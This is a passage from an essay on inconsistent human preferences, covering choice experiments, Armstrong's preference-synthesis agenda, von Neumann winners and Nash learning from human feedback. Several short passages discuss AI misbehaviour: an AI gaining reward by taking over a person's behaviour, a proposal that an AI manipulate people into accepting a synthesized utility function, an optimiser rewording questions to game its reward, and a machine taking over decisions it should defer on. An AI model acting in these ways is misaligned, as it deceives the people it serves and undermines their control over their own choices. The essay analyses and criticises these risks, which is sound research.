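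For example, one option paid €30 on 20 of the numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The second paid €30 on 20, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42. The first is better by the dominance rule because it has more €9 prizes. But on 20 of the numbers, the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who took the second could never miss out by more than €21, so a person who hates large regrets might knowingly choose the worse option.

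Support for the rules was lower than in Ohio: 83% rather than 90% for dominance, 68% rather than 83% for transitivity, and 40% rather than 82% for branch independence. The two experiments differed in country, in how precisely they stated the rules, and in which other rules they presented alongside them, so we can't say which difference mattered. Still, a preference for a rule seems to depend on how it is presented, much as the price people will pay for a keyboard can. Dominance was the most popular rule both times and branch independence the least, although in Ohio branch independence was only one percentage point behind transitivity.

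Herweg and colleagues counted each person's record on each of the four rules as one case, which gave 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person never broke the rule, either when first choosing or after the chance to revise. The researchers consider another 240 cases clear to interpret. They call a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional. Dominance was the only rule with as many mistakes as intentional violations.

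This figure probably overstates how often people reject a rule after thinking about it. People who declined a rule at the start, perhaps because they didn't understand it, and then changed nothing could count as breaking it intentionally. Only those who went back and changed their choices counted as having made a mistake. The Ohio figures probably understate it, since Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people who had declined a rule no chance to reconsider choices that broke it. In both experiments, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (41% and 39% in Bonn).

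### Two answers side by side

Researchers can also point out an inconsistency without mentioning a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Some pairs of questions offered the same investments in different forms, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions. When students could revise their answers, they could change one, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, could rank the options or decline to.

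The main results come from 237 students who repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later. Their answers to differently framed questions were inconsistent 22.4% of the time at first and 8.4% by the end of the second visit. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. Because the students were prompted again on the second visit, the final figures don't show how many had kept to their earlier corrections between visits.

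About half the time, the researchers showed students pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of answers that conflicted. So they weren't changing answers just because somebody had asked. This control can't rule out a wish to appear consistent, though, because a student with that wish would also leave matching answers alone.

Better evidence against that explanation comes from the one principle the students didn't move towards, which is roughly that outcomes that could have happened but didn't should make no difference to a choice. Students kept breaking this principle at about the same rate through every round of reconsideration on both visits. If they had only wanted to look consistent, they should have made these answers consistent too. The regrets in the Bonn experiment are also about what might have been, so some people may have a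 settled view, contrary to the standard theory, that what might have been matters.

According to Gaudeul and Crosetto's *Fast, Then Slow* (2023), revising choices also weakens the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option (a decoy) makes a similar but better one more popular. Another version of the paper, *Fast then Slow*, describes two experiments in which people chose under continuous time pressure and could keep changing their minds. In the first seconds they favoured the option the decoy resembled. They then revised their choices until the effect had shrunk or vanished, except when the main options were equally good.

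This is useful evidence that a person's first answer can differ from the one they would settle on moments later. But the participants were looking for the option with the highest objective value, as a shopper might compare prices per kilo. Their revisions brought them closer to a predetermined correct answer. When Mara revises a choice between an apple and an orange, nobody can check her new answer in the same way.

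### Savage's second thoughts

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to create the modern theory of rational choice, once broke one of its rules himself. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him about some imaginary gambles. Savage later described them as tickets in a lottery:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
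| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they seem irrelevant to either choice. If we cover that column, the two choices are identical, so it is odd that he chose differently. Once Savage saw this, he switched to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

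In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) ask what the error was. Allais had described the gambles by their overall chances, so that Gamble 3 offered an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage understood these figures. Described that way, the difference between an 89% and a 90% chance of nothing looks trivial, whereas the table draws attention to the one ticket that wins $500,000 in Gamble 3 and nothing in Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage changed his preference because he approved of looking at the gambles as the table presents them.

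Savage's own comparison was with a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any different. He then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage thought this showed that buying the radio would be a mistake. But the man could also conclude that he had been too stingy about radios, since the arithmetic is consistent with either conclusion.

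Savage admitted that he still felt some attraction to Gamble 4, but he continued to side against that attraction while he felt it. Mara's wish about her craving has the same form, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest that one could represent Savage's approval as a second-order mental state. However, they doubt that other people share it. Someone who followed the same reasoning might reject the other preference instead, or might find the old one returning as soon as she thought about the overall chances again.

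In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage's argument would persuade other people. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% of the 29 participants began with the same pattern of choices as Savage. They read an argument against that pattern by a fictional Dr S, while the others read an argument for it by a Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. The sample was tiny and the gambles were imaginary, but Herweg and colleagues report that later experiments, run to modern standards, have supported the finding.

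This counts against the idea that everyone really accepts Savage's rule and breaks it only through carelessness. It counts less against the structural view, which doesn't require people to hold any particular standard. Someone who understands Dr S's argument and still wants the guaranteed $500,000 may have a firm attitude towards her own choices. But someone who had stopped paying attention would also have kept her answers, so unchanged answers alone don't show that a person has such an attitude.

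### Defending answers that people never gave

Research on what psychologists call choice blindness gives reason to doubt an assumption behind all these experiments, that people who stand by a rule or a choice are reporting an attitude they already have. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes, by sleight of hand, the rejected one, and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained why they had picked a face they had just turned down.

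A preference between two similar strangers may be too weak to remember, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then secretly altered two of them on the form so that each person's answer expressed the opposite view. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it coherently.

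Some of these people may have been too polite to object, or may have misremembered an answer on a subject they did care about. Even so, the result weakens any argument based on how fluently people defend a principle. Mara could give a doctor excellent reasons for wanting to quit that she had thought of on the spot.

A wish to defend whatever they had already said can't explain why people in Ohio changed their choices to fit the rules so much more often than they gave up the rules. Each person saw on the screen that she had selected the rule, so she might have defended it only because it appeared to be hers. But she also saw the choices she had made between lotteries, which were equally hers, and she had to give up one or the other.

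Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed people the conflict when they had accepted both a rule and its opposite. Of those who then dropped just one of the two, 89% dropped the absurd one. Few people were in this position, but their decisions suggest that they were responding to the content of the rules. They could have done so even if they had never thought about transitivity before, because a person can form an attitude towards a new rule using standards she has had for years. The sessions in Ohio took about an hour and those in Bonn about 90 minutes, which is too short to show whether such attitudes last. Researchers would have to ask people again later to find out.

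### Paying to be held to a wish

People sometimes spend money to restrict their own future choices, which is harder to explain as politeness. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Account holders took a urine test for nicotine after six months, and anyone who failed lost the whole balance to charity. A smoker who was content to keep smoking would have no financial reason to open such an account.

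Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Smokers randomly selected for the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months, when no money was at stake. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 3/0.11, or 27 percentage points. For this minority, a decision made on one day seems to have changed what they did for a year, in all the places where they used to smoke, which is the kind of effect the structural view predicts. The refusals are harder to interpret, because a smoker who very much wants to quit may still refuse if she expects to lose her money.

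However, accepting a commitment is not always a sign of self-knowledge. For *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would penalise them for going too little. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But the researchers also offered contracts that would penalise people for going too often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to see how a settled wish about exercise could explain both decisions.

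Acceptance also had little to do with how far people fell short of their plans, or how far they expected to. Information that made people more aware of this problem reduced demand for the contracts. Some people had probably accepted because the offer sounded virtuous, or because they were unsure what it was worth to them. The contracts to exercise less reveal this, just as the absurd rules reveal obedience. Mara's eight acceptances out of ten would be better evidence that she wants to quit if she had also turned down, in the same surgery, a course on how to enjoy smoking more.

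## Armstrong's method for building one utility function from inconsistent preferences

Meta-preferences can be useful even if they aren't perfectly orderly. If Mara wants to be rid of her craving but is happy for her taste in fruit to vary, someone could use those wishes to decide how much each of her other preferences should count. In 2019, Armstrong proposed a detailed way of doing this in a research agenda he labelled version 0.9. He wanted to combine the preferences a person has at a given time into a single utility function that a powerful AI could safely pursue. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Armstrong left most of the inference to the AI, but thought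 people had to build in the right assumptions first.

Armstrong did not think that people already have utility functions. He wanted to make one because he expected an AI's utility function to survive when the AI modified itself, while a less orderly set of goals might drift. A utility function is also easier to move from one AI or situation to another.

### Why choices alone can't show what someone wants

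An earlier paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), considers an AI that can already predict what a person will do in every situation. To find out what she wants, the AI has to explain her behaviour in two parts. A reward function scores each action by how much she wants it. A planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes.

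An AI that knows exactly when Mara will smoke could conclude that she wants to do what she does and always succeeds. It could equally conclude that she wants the opposite and always fails, or that she wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the rewards. All three explanations fit perfectly, because any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Watching Mara for longer won't help the AI choose between them, because the pairs that fit all make the same predictions.

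Preferring simple explanations probably wouldn't exclude the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct pair contains enough information to work out Mara's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs come close to that minimum because each adds only a line or two. A sensible pair would probably need a longer program, since it would have to specify how strong her craving is, how much worse her judgement gets in a pub and how far an arbitrary number changes what she pays for a keyboard.

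Nor does simplicity favour a sensible account over its exact reverse. Write *R* for a reward function and *p* for a planner, and let −*p* be the planner that reverses any reward function before acting on it. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length. An AI that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that Mara wants to ruin her lungs but is very bad at pursuing that goal.

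The results about the absurd and reversed pairs hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language that gave the sensible pair a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. Even without the conjecture, an AI can't use simplicity to determine whether to help Mara or thwart her.

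People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour. One plausible assumption is that it matters how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell them apart if they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

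The problem arises as soon as we allow that some of Mara's choices might be mistakes, even if all her choices fit a single ranking.

### Judgements inside a person's head

Armstrong therefore started from people's thoughts. He defined a partial preference as a person's judgement, within their mental model of two situations, that one is better than the other. The situations usually differ in only one respect. Mara makes such a judgement when she wishes she were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley in case someone mugs her. Each judgement has a weight that represents how strongly she feels. Armstrong acknowledged that treating these judgements as preferences is an assumption that people choose to make.

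His first formal definition compared only two fixed values at a time. According to *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, the definition left out judgements as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is", so he changed it.

Mara has very few of these judgements in mind at any moment, so Armstrong added the ones that a short question would bring out, which he called one-step hypotheticals. The question may be strange, but it can't include a long story that might sway her. It also has to be the first such question in the period under study, perhaps a week, so that the AI can't lead her step by step to a view she would never have reached otherwise. The AI would estimate what she would think if asked millions of these questions, without anyone actually asking them.

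These limits matter because an AI that has to satisfy Mara's preferences would benefit from giving her ones that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can raise its expected score by taking over a person's behaviour, and that the incentive to do so is greater if the person isn't fully rational.

Armstrong recognised that one-step hypotheticals reduce the AI's influence but not the influence of wording. The definition also doesn't distinguish judgements people already held from those they form in response to a question. If Mara first thinks about a wetland when someone asks what she would pay to protect it, the judgement she then forms still counts. Armstrong gave less weight to judgements about extreme situations, where people's concepts may break down, but many of the reversals in experiments involve ordinary bets.

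Armstrong did try to remove the effects of false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to date a particular man because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI would record that she wants happiness and respect, and would steer her away from the man.

### From comparisons to a utility function

The AI then sorts the partial preferences. Some concern the world, such as wanting scientists to understand black holes. Others concern the person's identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself. Meta-preferences concern other preferences, or how the AI should combine them.

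Armstrong's utility function has to cover every possible world, but a comparison between two situations covers only those two. The AI therefore groups similar judgements and extends them to new situations. Mara's fear of the alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Armstrong thought standard machine learning could do this. One reader, who valued conscious happiness but couldn't say which physical systems have it, doubted that machine learning would solve such a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but said the problem belonged to an earlier step, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to.

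The AI also has to fit numbers to judgements that conflict. Suppose Mara judges apples better than oranges by 4, oranges better than pears by 4, and pears better than apples by 1. No utility function matches all three judgements, but a common statistical method finds the numbers that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Here it gives apples 2, oranges 1 and pears 0. This ranking removes the cycle by keeping the order of the two strong judgements and reversing the weak one. If all three differences had been 4, the method would have given all three fruits the same number.

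Missing preferences can cause odder results than conflicting ones. A complete utility function needs a value for every option, so Armstrong's procedure must assign values even to options a person has never compared. He tried it on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot disliked seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt, but had no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. Because no preference linked the two, the procedure gave the belt and floor positions the same average value. It therefore rated some places on the belt above the floor, which Armstrong thought contrary to common sense.

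Armstrong proposed combining different preferences by multiplying each by its weight and adding the results. He expected compromises to emerge from the sum, because few preferences are exact opposites. A kind person with murderous impulses, for instance, could do charity work and play violent games.

Armstrong thought identity preferences might need different treatment. Suppose Mara wants to be both a good sister and a good colleague. One life scores 9 as a sister and 1 as a colleague, while another scores 5 and 4. The first life has the higher total, 10 to 9. If she would hate to fail completely at either, we should compare the lower scores instead, and the second life is better, 4 to 1. He suggested using a smoothed version of this minimum for such cases.

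### A meta-preference that changes the weights

In Armstrong's method, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. In his robot example, a meta-preference could reduce another preference's weight by at most its own weight, and never below zero.

Suppose Mara's desire to smoke has a weight of 5 and her desire for health has a weight of 3. Smoking satisfies the first completely and the second not at all, and quitting does the reverse. Nicotine gum satisfies 70% of the craving and 90% of her concern for health. With no meta-preference, gum scores

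5 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.2,

against 5 for smoking and 3 for quitting. Now add her wish that the craving counted for less, with different possible weights.

| Weight of the wish | Craving's new weight | Smoking | Gum | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

If gum isn't available, smoking still ranks first when the wish has a weight of 1, but quitting ranks above it when the weight is 3. Armstrong intended the ranking to depend on the weight, because he didn't want a vague wish to conform to some standard to overrule a deep love for another person just because the wish was higher-order.

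Meta-preferences can also apply to whole classes of preference. *Moral as a preference label* gives the example of people who want the preferences they consider moral to count for more than merely selfish ones, even when they are unsure which preferences are moral.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends copying how people actually trade preferences off against each other, rather than deciding for them. That would be risky for Mara. She smokes at 90% of opportunities, so weights taken from her behaviour would favour the craving before her wish had any effect.

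### When meta-preferences conflict

Two meta-preferences about the same desire cause no special difficulty, because the AI can weigh one against the other before applying the result. It's harder when they are about each other. Suppose Mara has a strict wish and an easygoing wish, each with a weight of 2, and each is a wish that the other should count for less. If *s* and *e* are their final weights, then

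*s* = 2 − *e* and *e* = 2 − *s*.

These are the same equation, so any two weights that add up to 2 satisfy it. Whichever wish the AI applies first, strict or easygoing, cancels the other.

Armstrong avoided such loops by ordering meta-preferences and letting each refer only to those below it. This guarantees an answer, but Mara's two wishes don't show which should come first. A critic of this general approach objected that it moves conflicts up a level, where there may be infinitely many stable ways to settle them. Another writer accepted this but replied that many of those outcomes could be good, and that any procedure that supposedly finds a unique one must favour it at some step.

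A meta-preference can also refer to itself. "Simple meta-preferences should count for nothing" is itself a simple meta-preference. If it counts, it should be ignored, but if it is ignored, there is no longer a reason to ignore it. Armstrong thought logicians' methods could probably handle such paradoxes. He worried more about people's common tendency to reject values because someone else has imposed them. If an AI told Mara what she really preferred, she might well reject the answer, whatever it was. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes this rebellion as a general problem for methods like Armstrong's.

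Armstrong suggested involving people in building their own utility functions to make them more willing to accept the results. He also suggested that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting the result, if everyone was confident it was safe. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and want to rebel even more. That seems right, and such manipulation also fits badly with Armstrong's efforts to prevent the AI from influencing people's answers.

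### Making an ordering that wasn't there

Armstrong said that his method constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering one. His earlier essay *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes the preferences it starts from as a "contradictory, messy, incoherent mess". Different choices about weights, order and ways of combining preferences would produce different results, and he hoped that all of them would be acceptable. If Mara strongly fears some outcome, the synthesis includes that fear, which pushes the result away from that outcome. But the result is adequate only by the person's own standards, and Armstrong accepted that a bigot's utility function would be bigoted.

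In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried a rough version of the process on himself by ranking the main Star Wars films. He knew at once that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. He compared the rest on whatever seemed relevant, such as characters or emotional power, then removed the cycles. He thought he would have produced a substantially different order in another mood. Knowing that other people would read the list also made him favour reasons he could defend, so he ranked *The Rise of Skywalker* lower than his enjoyment of it suggested.

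The exercise supports Armstrong's claim that people can make an ordering where none existed, but it is less encouraging about meta-preferences. He identified three in his own thinking: he wanted to avoid cycles, he liked defensible criteria, and he wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film. He was unsure whether all three were genuine meta-preferences, and the last looked to him more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category was unclear, the part of his agenda that dealt with meta-preferences needed work.

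Worley, commenting on Armstrong's ranking, questioned whether people have meta-preferences that "behave in systematic ways" at all. When Armstrong asked how to classify "I want to want to write", Worley called it "a statistical regularity over statistical regularities over preferences". But a regularity among someone's desires, like a count of Mara's cigarettes, doesn't show which desire she would rather have. Armstrong's method doesn't establish that Mara's wish deserves its special role either, because the designer chose the rule that a meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences instead of joining the sum as one more.

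### Steiner's criticisms

Steiner, who had argued against Worley that preferences are real at a higher level of description, sympathised with Armstrong's aims. But in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner objected that people are unreliable about how to combine their own preferences and often recommend principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. Armstrong's method relies on people's principles for combining preferences because it collects answers to separate short questions, each from a person with no memory of the others, and must then make the answers consistent. Steiner would rather have the AI build a full model of the person and get the consistency from that.

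A reader of Steiner's essay suggested a simpler remedy. The AI could find cases where plausible interpretations of someone's values conflict, and keep asking her about them until few interpretations remained. Steiner replied that people also give contradictory and unprincipled answers about situations far from everyday life, where the AI would most need help.

Another reader had raised a similar worry with Armstrong, that many people have terrible meta-preferences. He answered that he would give more weight to such people's ordinary preferences, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences held confidently but out of ignorance. This would limit the damage, but someone has to decide which meta-preferences come from ignorance, and people's own views about that are meta-preferences too.

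Steiner also thought too many parts of the agenda were designed by hand. Image recognition researchers had spent years choosing which features computers should look for, then got better results from large models that learned their own. A reader made a similar point about a summary of the agenda. Armstrong agreed that such methods might learn how people understand one another's minds, given the right data, but said this wouldn't settle what people want where their preferences are undefined.

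Steiner's deepest point was that the AI has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. A person is a cluster of atoms, and has preferences only when described in some simplified way. The utility function therefore belongs to the AI's model of the person, and the best the AI can do is to model people as they want to be modelled. Steiner found this idea liberating, and Armstrong replied that it was one of the reasons he spoke of synthesising preferences.

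They agreed that there is no hidden utility function to find. But Steiner's conclusion goes too far if it means that nothing can count against a synthesis. Mara's judgements, regrets and attempts to quit are facts about her, and a utility function that ignored them all would be a bad model. These facts can rule out many utility functions without determining a single correct one.

### Later work

Armstrong kept revising the method. In *Toy model #6*, he made rationality an explicit part of resolving conflicting preferences. The original agenda had included rationality only indirectly, through people's wishes about how the AI should combine their preferences.

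By September 2022 he was working at a company called Aligned AI on a problem he called concept extrapolation. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as extending a concept sensibly when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. For instance, an AI might learn to recognise happiness from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it. If it later sees a smiling face labelled "sad", it has to work out whether it was learning about faces or words. Extending Mara's fear of an alley to every possible world in the 2019 agenda had required a solution to this problem, which he had largely left to machine learning.

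Armstrong still denied that there was a "true essence of human value". But he no longer proposed a single order for the steps. An AI might extend people's everyday values first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and adjust the everyday values to match. He told AXRP that nobody really knew which would work better, and that the question was more experimental than theoretical.

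Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether the end product should be a utility function. They reject the common assumption that a utility function describes human behaviour reasonably well, and Armstrong would agree. They also challenge the assumption that being rational means maximising expected utility. Armstrong's method doesn't need people to be rational in that sense, but it does give the AI a utility function to maximise.

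## How much structure optimisation needs

Armstrong set out to build a utility function because he wanted a target that a powerful AI could safely pursue. Worley's fourth premise is that patterns in people's choices need not meet the conditions for a utility function. An optimiser can still use other targets that require much less structure, one of which exists even when a person's preferences are circular.

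### A mixture that no option beats

Suppose Mara picks apples over oranges, oranges over pears, and pears over apples, each two-thirds of the time. She might do this if she went by whichever standard came to mind. A grocer who knows these figures has to put one fruit in her basket each morning. Whichever fruit the grocer chooses, a rival could offer another that Mara would usually prefer.

The grocer can do better by picking at random, with an equal chance of each fruit. Suppose the rival always offers an apple, and Mara tosses a coin when both offer the same thing. The chance that she takes the grocer's fruit is

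1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2,

where the three terms cover the mornings when the grocer offers an apple, an orange and a pear. The sum is the same if the rival always offers oranges or always offers pears. No single fruit beats the mixture more than half the time, and neither does any mixture of fruits.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call such a mixture a von Neumann winner. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. If *w*(a) is the probability of picking option a, the requirement is that

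Σ *w*(a) P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every option b,

where the sum runs over all the options and P(b,b) counts as 1/2.

Every fixed table of choice probabilities has a von Neumann winner. To see why, suppose the grocer and the rival each announce a mixture, and Mara's choices decide who wins. One side's gain is the other's loss, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies: announcing first is no disadvantage, even though the other side hears the choice before making its own, as long as both may use mixtures. Whoever announces second can secure a tie by copying the other's mixture. By the theorem, whoever announces first can therefore secure a tie too, and the mixture that does so is a von Neumann winner. This is true even if Mara's preferences are not transitive.

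The shares need not be equal. The participant with circular preferences in Kalenscher's gambling experiment chose the $400 gamble over the $425 one by a margin of 30 percentage points, the $425 over the $450 by 80, and the $450 over the $400 by 20. In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the $400 gamble gets 80/130 (62%), the $425 gamble 20/130 (15%) and the $450 gamble 30/130 (23%). An optimiser could aim for this mixture even though no utility function represents the person's usual choices.

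If one option usually beats every other, it is the von Neumann winner, even if it wins only 51% of the time. Mara smokes at 90% of her opportunities, so an optimiser using a table of her choices between smoking and abstaining would give her cigarettes every time. Her wish not to want them has no effect because it isn't in the table. The von Neumann winner exists even when preferences form cycles, but it gives meta-preferences no special authority.

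### Learning from comparisons without scores

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually start by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

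In Mara's cycle, each fruit wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score. That seems harmless until someone adds a second, identical orange. Apples usually beat oranges, so their average rises to

(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9,

while oranges stay at 1/2 and pears fall to 4/9. Apples now come first only because there are more oranges to compare them with. The von Neumann winner would still give apples and pears a third each, and the two oranges would share the rest. (Near-duplicates can still change the mixture, according to Halpern and colleagues.)

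Nash learning from human feedback does not use the scores. It trains a model on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and two copies of the chatbot compete to produce the preferred answer. When neither copy can improve, the result is a von Neumann winner, modified by a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour.

Several papers develop this idea. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a way to train towards the modified winner. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, because ordinary reward models impose transitivity. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also allows cycles, but replaces the contest with a sequence in which people tend to prefer each new answer to the last. *Context-dependent agent evaluation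 with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same equilibrium to compare AI agents.

Most of this work pools many people's comparisons, so its success wouldn't show that individuals' choices form cycles. But the mathematics is the same whether a table of comparisons describes one person or many.

Aiming at a von Neumann winner can have the odd result that an option loses share when someone comes to like it more. Suppose Kalenscher's participant came to like the $400 gamble more, and chose it over the $425 one 80% of the time instead of 65%. The margin between those two would double to 60 points, and the $400 gamble's share would fall from 62% to 80/160, or 50%. This happens because the change weakens the $425 gamble, which usually beats the $450 one. The $450 gamble therefore gains share, and it usually beats the $400 gamble.

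Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found the same thing with real rankings. They used 1,399 sets of rankings from an OpenAI dataset. In each set, about 17 people ranked four answers to a question. In one case, moving an answer up in one person's ranking cut its probability from 0.59 to 0.45. With a weak penalty for straying, such reversals appeared in about 5% of the sets where one person could make a noticeable difference. They disappeared when the penalty was ten times as strong, but a stronger penalty also makes the chatbot learn less from the feedback.

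The order of training mattered more. Holliday and colleagues split the people behind each set of rankings into two groups and applied the method to one group's rankings, then the other's. With the weak penalty, reversing the order changed the result noticeably in at least 18% of the sets, and in those sets it typically moved a third or more of the probability to different answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, doesn't depend on order in this way, but in one example, adding a person who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27.

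### When neither option is better

An ordering can also fail because it has gaps. Suppose Mara must choose between a job near her nieces and a better-paid job abroad, and can't say that either is better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for one job should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Worley correctly remarked in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* that a ranking with gaps is not enough for expected utility theory, but such a ranking can still guide a choice.

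One method is to use several utility functions at once. Suppose one function gives the most weight to family and scores the nearby job 9 and the job abroad 3, while another gives the most weight to career and scores them 4 and 8. An assistant that counts an option as better only when both functions score it higher will not rank these two jobs. But it can rule out a third job that scores 2 and 6, because the job abroad scores higher on both functions, and leave the remaining choice to Mara. As long as there are finitely many options and the preferences that do exist contain no cycles, at least one option will remain.

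An assistant that ignores gaps in a person's preferences may misjudge her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a machine that learns what someone wants by watching her choose. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days, and a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will mistake this for irrationality. Earlier work that the paper builds on showed that a machine has less reason to defer to a person if it is confident about what she wants and regards her choices as unreliable. A machine that makes this mistake might therefore take over a decision she ought to make herself. The paper concludes that the machine must allow for incomplete preferences.

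Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest building AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't fit together into one utility function. A scheduling program can rank possible meeting times without ranking meetings against holidays.

Worley's fourth premise therefore rules out less than it seems to. Without an ordering, an optimiser may have to settle for a mixture of options that nothing beats, or for a shortlist, instead of a single best option. These are weaker but still well-defined kinds of success.

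### Who chooses the wording

The minimax theorem needs a fixed table. Suppose Mara picks A over B 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. The von Neumann winner is A under the first wording and B under the second, and neither table shows which wording to use.

If the two wordings come up equally often, her overall rate of choosing A is 50%. An optimiser that uses the first wording nine times in ten can raise it to

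0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The system can produce any rate from 30% to 70% by adjusting the proportions. If developers reward it for giving Mara what she chooses, and A is cheaper to supply, it can earn the reward by changing the question instead of improving what it offers.

This is a more serious problem than a cycle. Someone who controls the order of comparisons can also exploit a cycle, of course. If Mara first chooses between an apple and an orange, and then between her choice and a pear, she ends up with the pear

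2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

of the time, and with each of the other fruits only 2/9 of the time. A seller with too many pears would always introduce them last. But the von Neumann winner depends on all the pairs together, so an optimiser that aims at it gains nothing from rearranging them. Changing the wording is different because it changes the table itself.

Context causes less trouble when the system doesn't choose it. Dudík and colleagues also consider a system that sees some information before each choice, such as a description of the person using a search engine. They treat each rule for responding to that information as an option, and the minimax theorem then guarantees a mixture of rules that no other rule beats. In most of their analysis, each context is drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

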